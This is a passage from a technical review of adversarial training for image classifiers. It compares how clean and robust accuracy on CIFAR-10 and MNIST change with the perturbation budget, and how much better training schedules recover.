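In a simple version of such a task, suppose the attacker can change the sign of the last coordinate but cannot hide the others, whose values form the corners of a hypercube. Each corner has its own label, and the labels follow no pattern, so the corners in the training set give no information about the rest. A robust classifier has to label every corner correctly. With d = 31, there are about 1.07 billion corners, so 50,000 training examples reveal at most 0.005% of the labels, and changing the learning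 rate or schedule cannot supply the others.

Photographs have far more structure than this, so we can't use the example to predict how many images a robust network needs. But there is evidence that learning from limited data is also the main difficulty on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under attack, Stutz and colleagues' PGD-trained network classified most of its training images correctly but fewer than half of the test images, so its main problem was generalising rather than fitting the training data.

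### Clean accuracy at different budgets

The clearest comparison across small budgets is by Tsipras and colleagues, who trained the same type of residual network on CIFAR-10 at each budget. They also trained it on batches that were half clean and half attacked:

| Training budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, attacked images only | 92.2 | 89.6 | 86.5 | 79.6 |
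| Robust accuracy, attacked images only | | 69.9 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| Clean accuracy, half and half | | 90.1 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| Robust accuracy, half and half | | 69.1 | 55.6 | 37.6 |

At 8/255, the mixed batches raise clean accuracy by 5 points and lower robust accuracy by 4 points. With l2 attacks, clean accuracy similarly falls to 88.4% at a budget of 80/255 and 75.8% at 320/255. On MNIST, an l-infinity budget of 0.3 lowers clean accuracy only from 99.3% to 97.4%.

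Clean accuracy falls faster as the budget grows. The network trained only on attacked images loses about 1.3 points per additional 1/255 between 0 and 2/255, and about 1.7 between 4/255 and 8/255. Sitawarin and colleagues' 20-layer network had a similar clean accuracy at 8/255, then lost 2.1 points per 1/255 up to 16/255 and 2.8 from there to 24/255. The networks and training recipes differ, but the decline steepens within each experiment.

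Robust accuracy starts to fall at much smaller budgets. Xing and colleagues used the same budget for training and testing, and measured 94.1% without an attack, 89.8% at 0.5/255 and 87.2% at 1/255. They also connected a standard network to an adversarially trained one by a curve through weight space and plotted the clean training loss around the curve. At 0.5/255, both networks lay in the same region of low loss. As the budget grew, the adversarially trained network gradually moved out of that region. Its weights therefore became less like those of a good standard model, but the plots do not show whether it had to leave the region to become robust.

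Shaeiri and colleagues took CIFAR-10 models with weights robust at 8/255 and trained them further, and the resulting models extend the comparison to 32/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attacks on the two models they trained used 200 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255 | Attacked at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
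| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

At the target budget, robust accuracy falls from 53% to 32% and then 16%. But the rows differ in more than the budget. The first comes from a model by Engstrom and colleagues. The other two models trained for only five epochs at the larger budget, without the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) used in the earlier training. This short second phase may have preserved some clean accuracy at 16/255, and may have kept the model at 32/255 from learning as much as it could.

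The mix of errors also changes as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into errors on clean images and boundary errors, where an attack changes a correct prediction. At 8/255, clean errors account for 13 points of the 47-point robust error, and boundary errors account for the other 34. For the model trained at 32/255, the largest budget, clean errors account for 67 of the 84 points.

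Part of this may be unavoidable, since changes of 32/255 can alter what a picture shows. But the model trained at 32/255 is also less accurate than the one trained at 16/255 under an attack of 16/255 (24% compared with 32%). The same architecture can therefore have better weights for that attack than the ones training found at 32/255.

### How much a better schedule recovers

Comparing schedules at the same final budget also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost through optimisation. If a new schedule raises either clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other, ordinary training had missed a better model, but if the other falls, the schedule may only have traded one for the other.

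The table shows this comparison for Sitawarin and colleagues' curriculum runs, Fakorede and colleagues' low-budget phase, and Liu and colleagues' linear schedule. The first three rows give robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last two give it under AutoPGD.

| Setting | Change | Clean error | Share removed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.45 | curriculum (P-SAT) | 88.8% to about 2% | 98% | +47 points |
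| Imagenette, 16/255 | curriculum (H-SAT) | 50.9% to 30.9% | 39% | +7.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, wide network, 8/255 | low-budget phase | 13.8% to 11.1% | 20% | −0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8/255 | linear schedule | 28.3% to 23.6% | 17% | +0.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | linear schedule | 18.6% to 18.5% | under 1% | +1.6 points |

On MNIST, almost all the lost clean accuracy was recoverable, because ordinary training had produced a classifier that predicted the same class for every input. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the recoverable share ranges from almost nothing to about a fifth, depending on the network.

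These percentages are shares of all clean errors, including those that standard training would also make, so the low-budget phase recovered a larger share of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. For the wide network, Zhang and colleagues measured 95.3% clean accuracy with standard training. Adversarial training at a constant budget gave clean accuracy about 9 points lower, and the low-budget phase recovered 2.7 of those points, or roughly 30%. This estimate is approximate because it combines two papers with different training recipes.

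The schedules provide less information about CIFAR-10 at larger budgets. P-SAT gained two to four points of clean accuracy there for each point of robust accuracy it lost. The mixed batches at 8/255 gained only slightly more than one point for each point lost, so some of P-SAT's gain may come from better optimisation. The budgets and networks differ too much to say how much.

A schedule can also improve test accuracy by reducing overfitting, without finding weights that fit the training data better. In that case, the table overstates the effect of optimisation. It could also understate that effect, because even the better schedules may miss the best weights. Each schedule's final adversarial loss on the training images, measured with the same strong attack, would help to separate optimisation from generalisation. A lower training loss would be direct evidence of better optimisation, while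 higher test accuracy at the same training loss would point to better generalisation.
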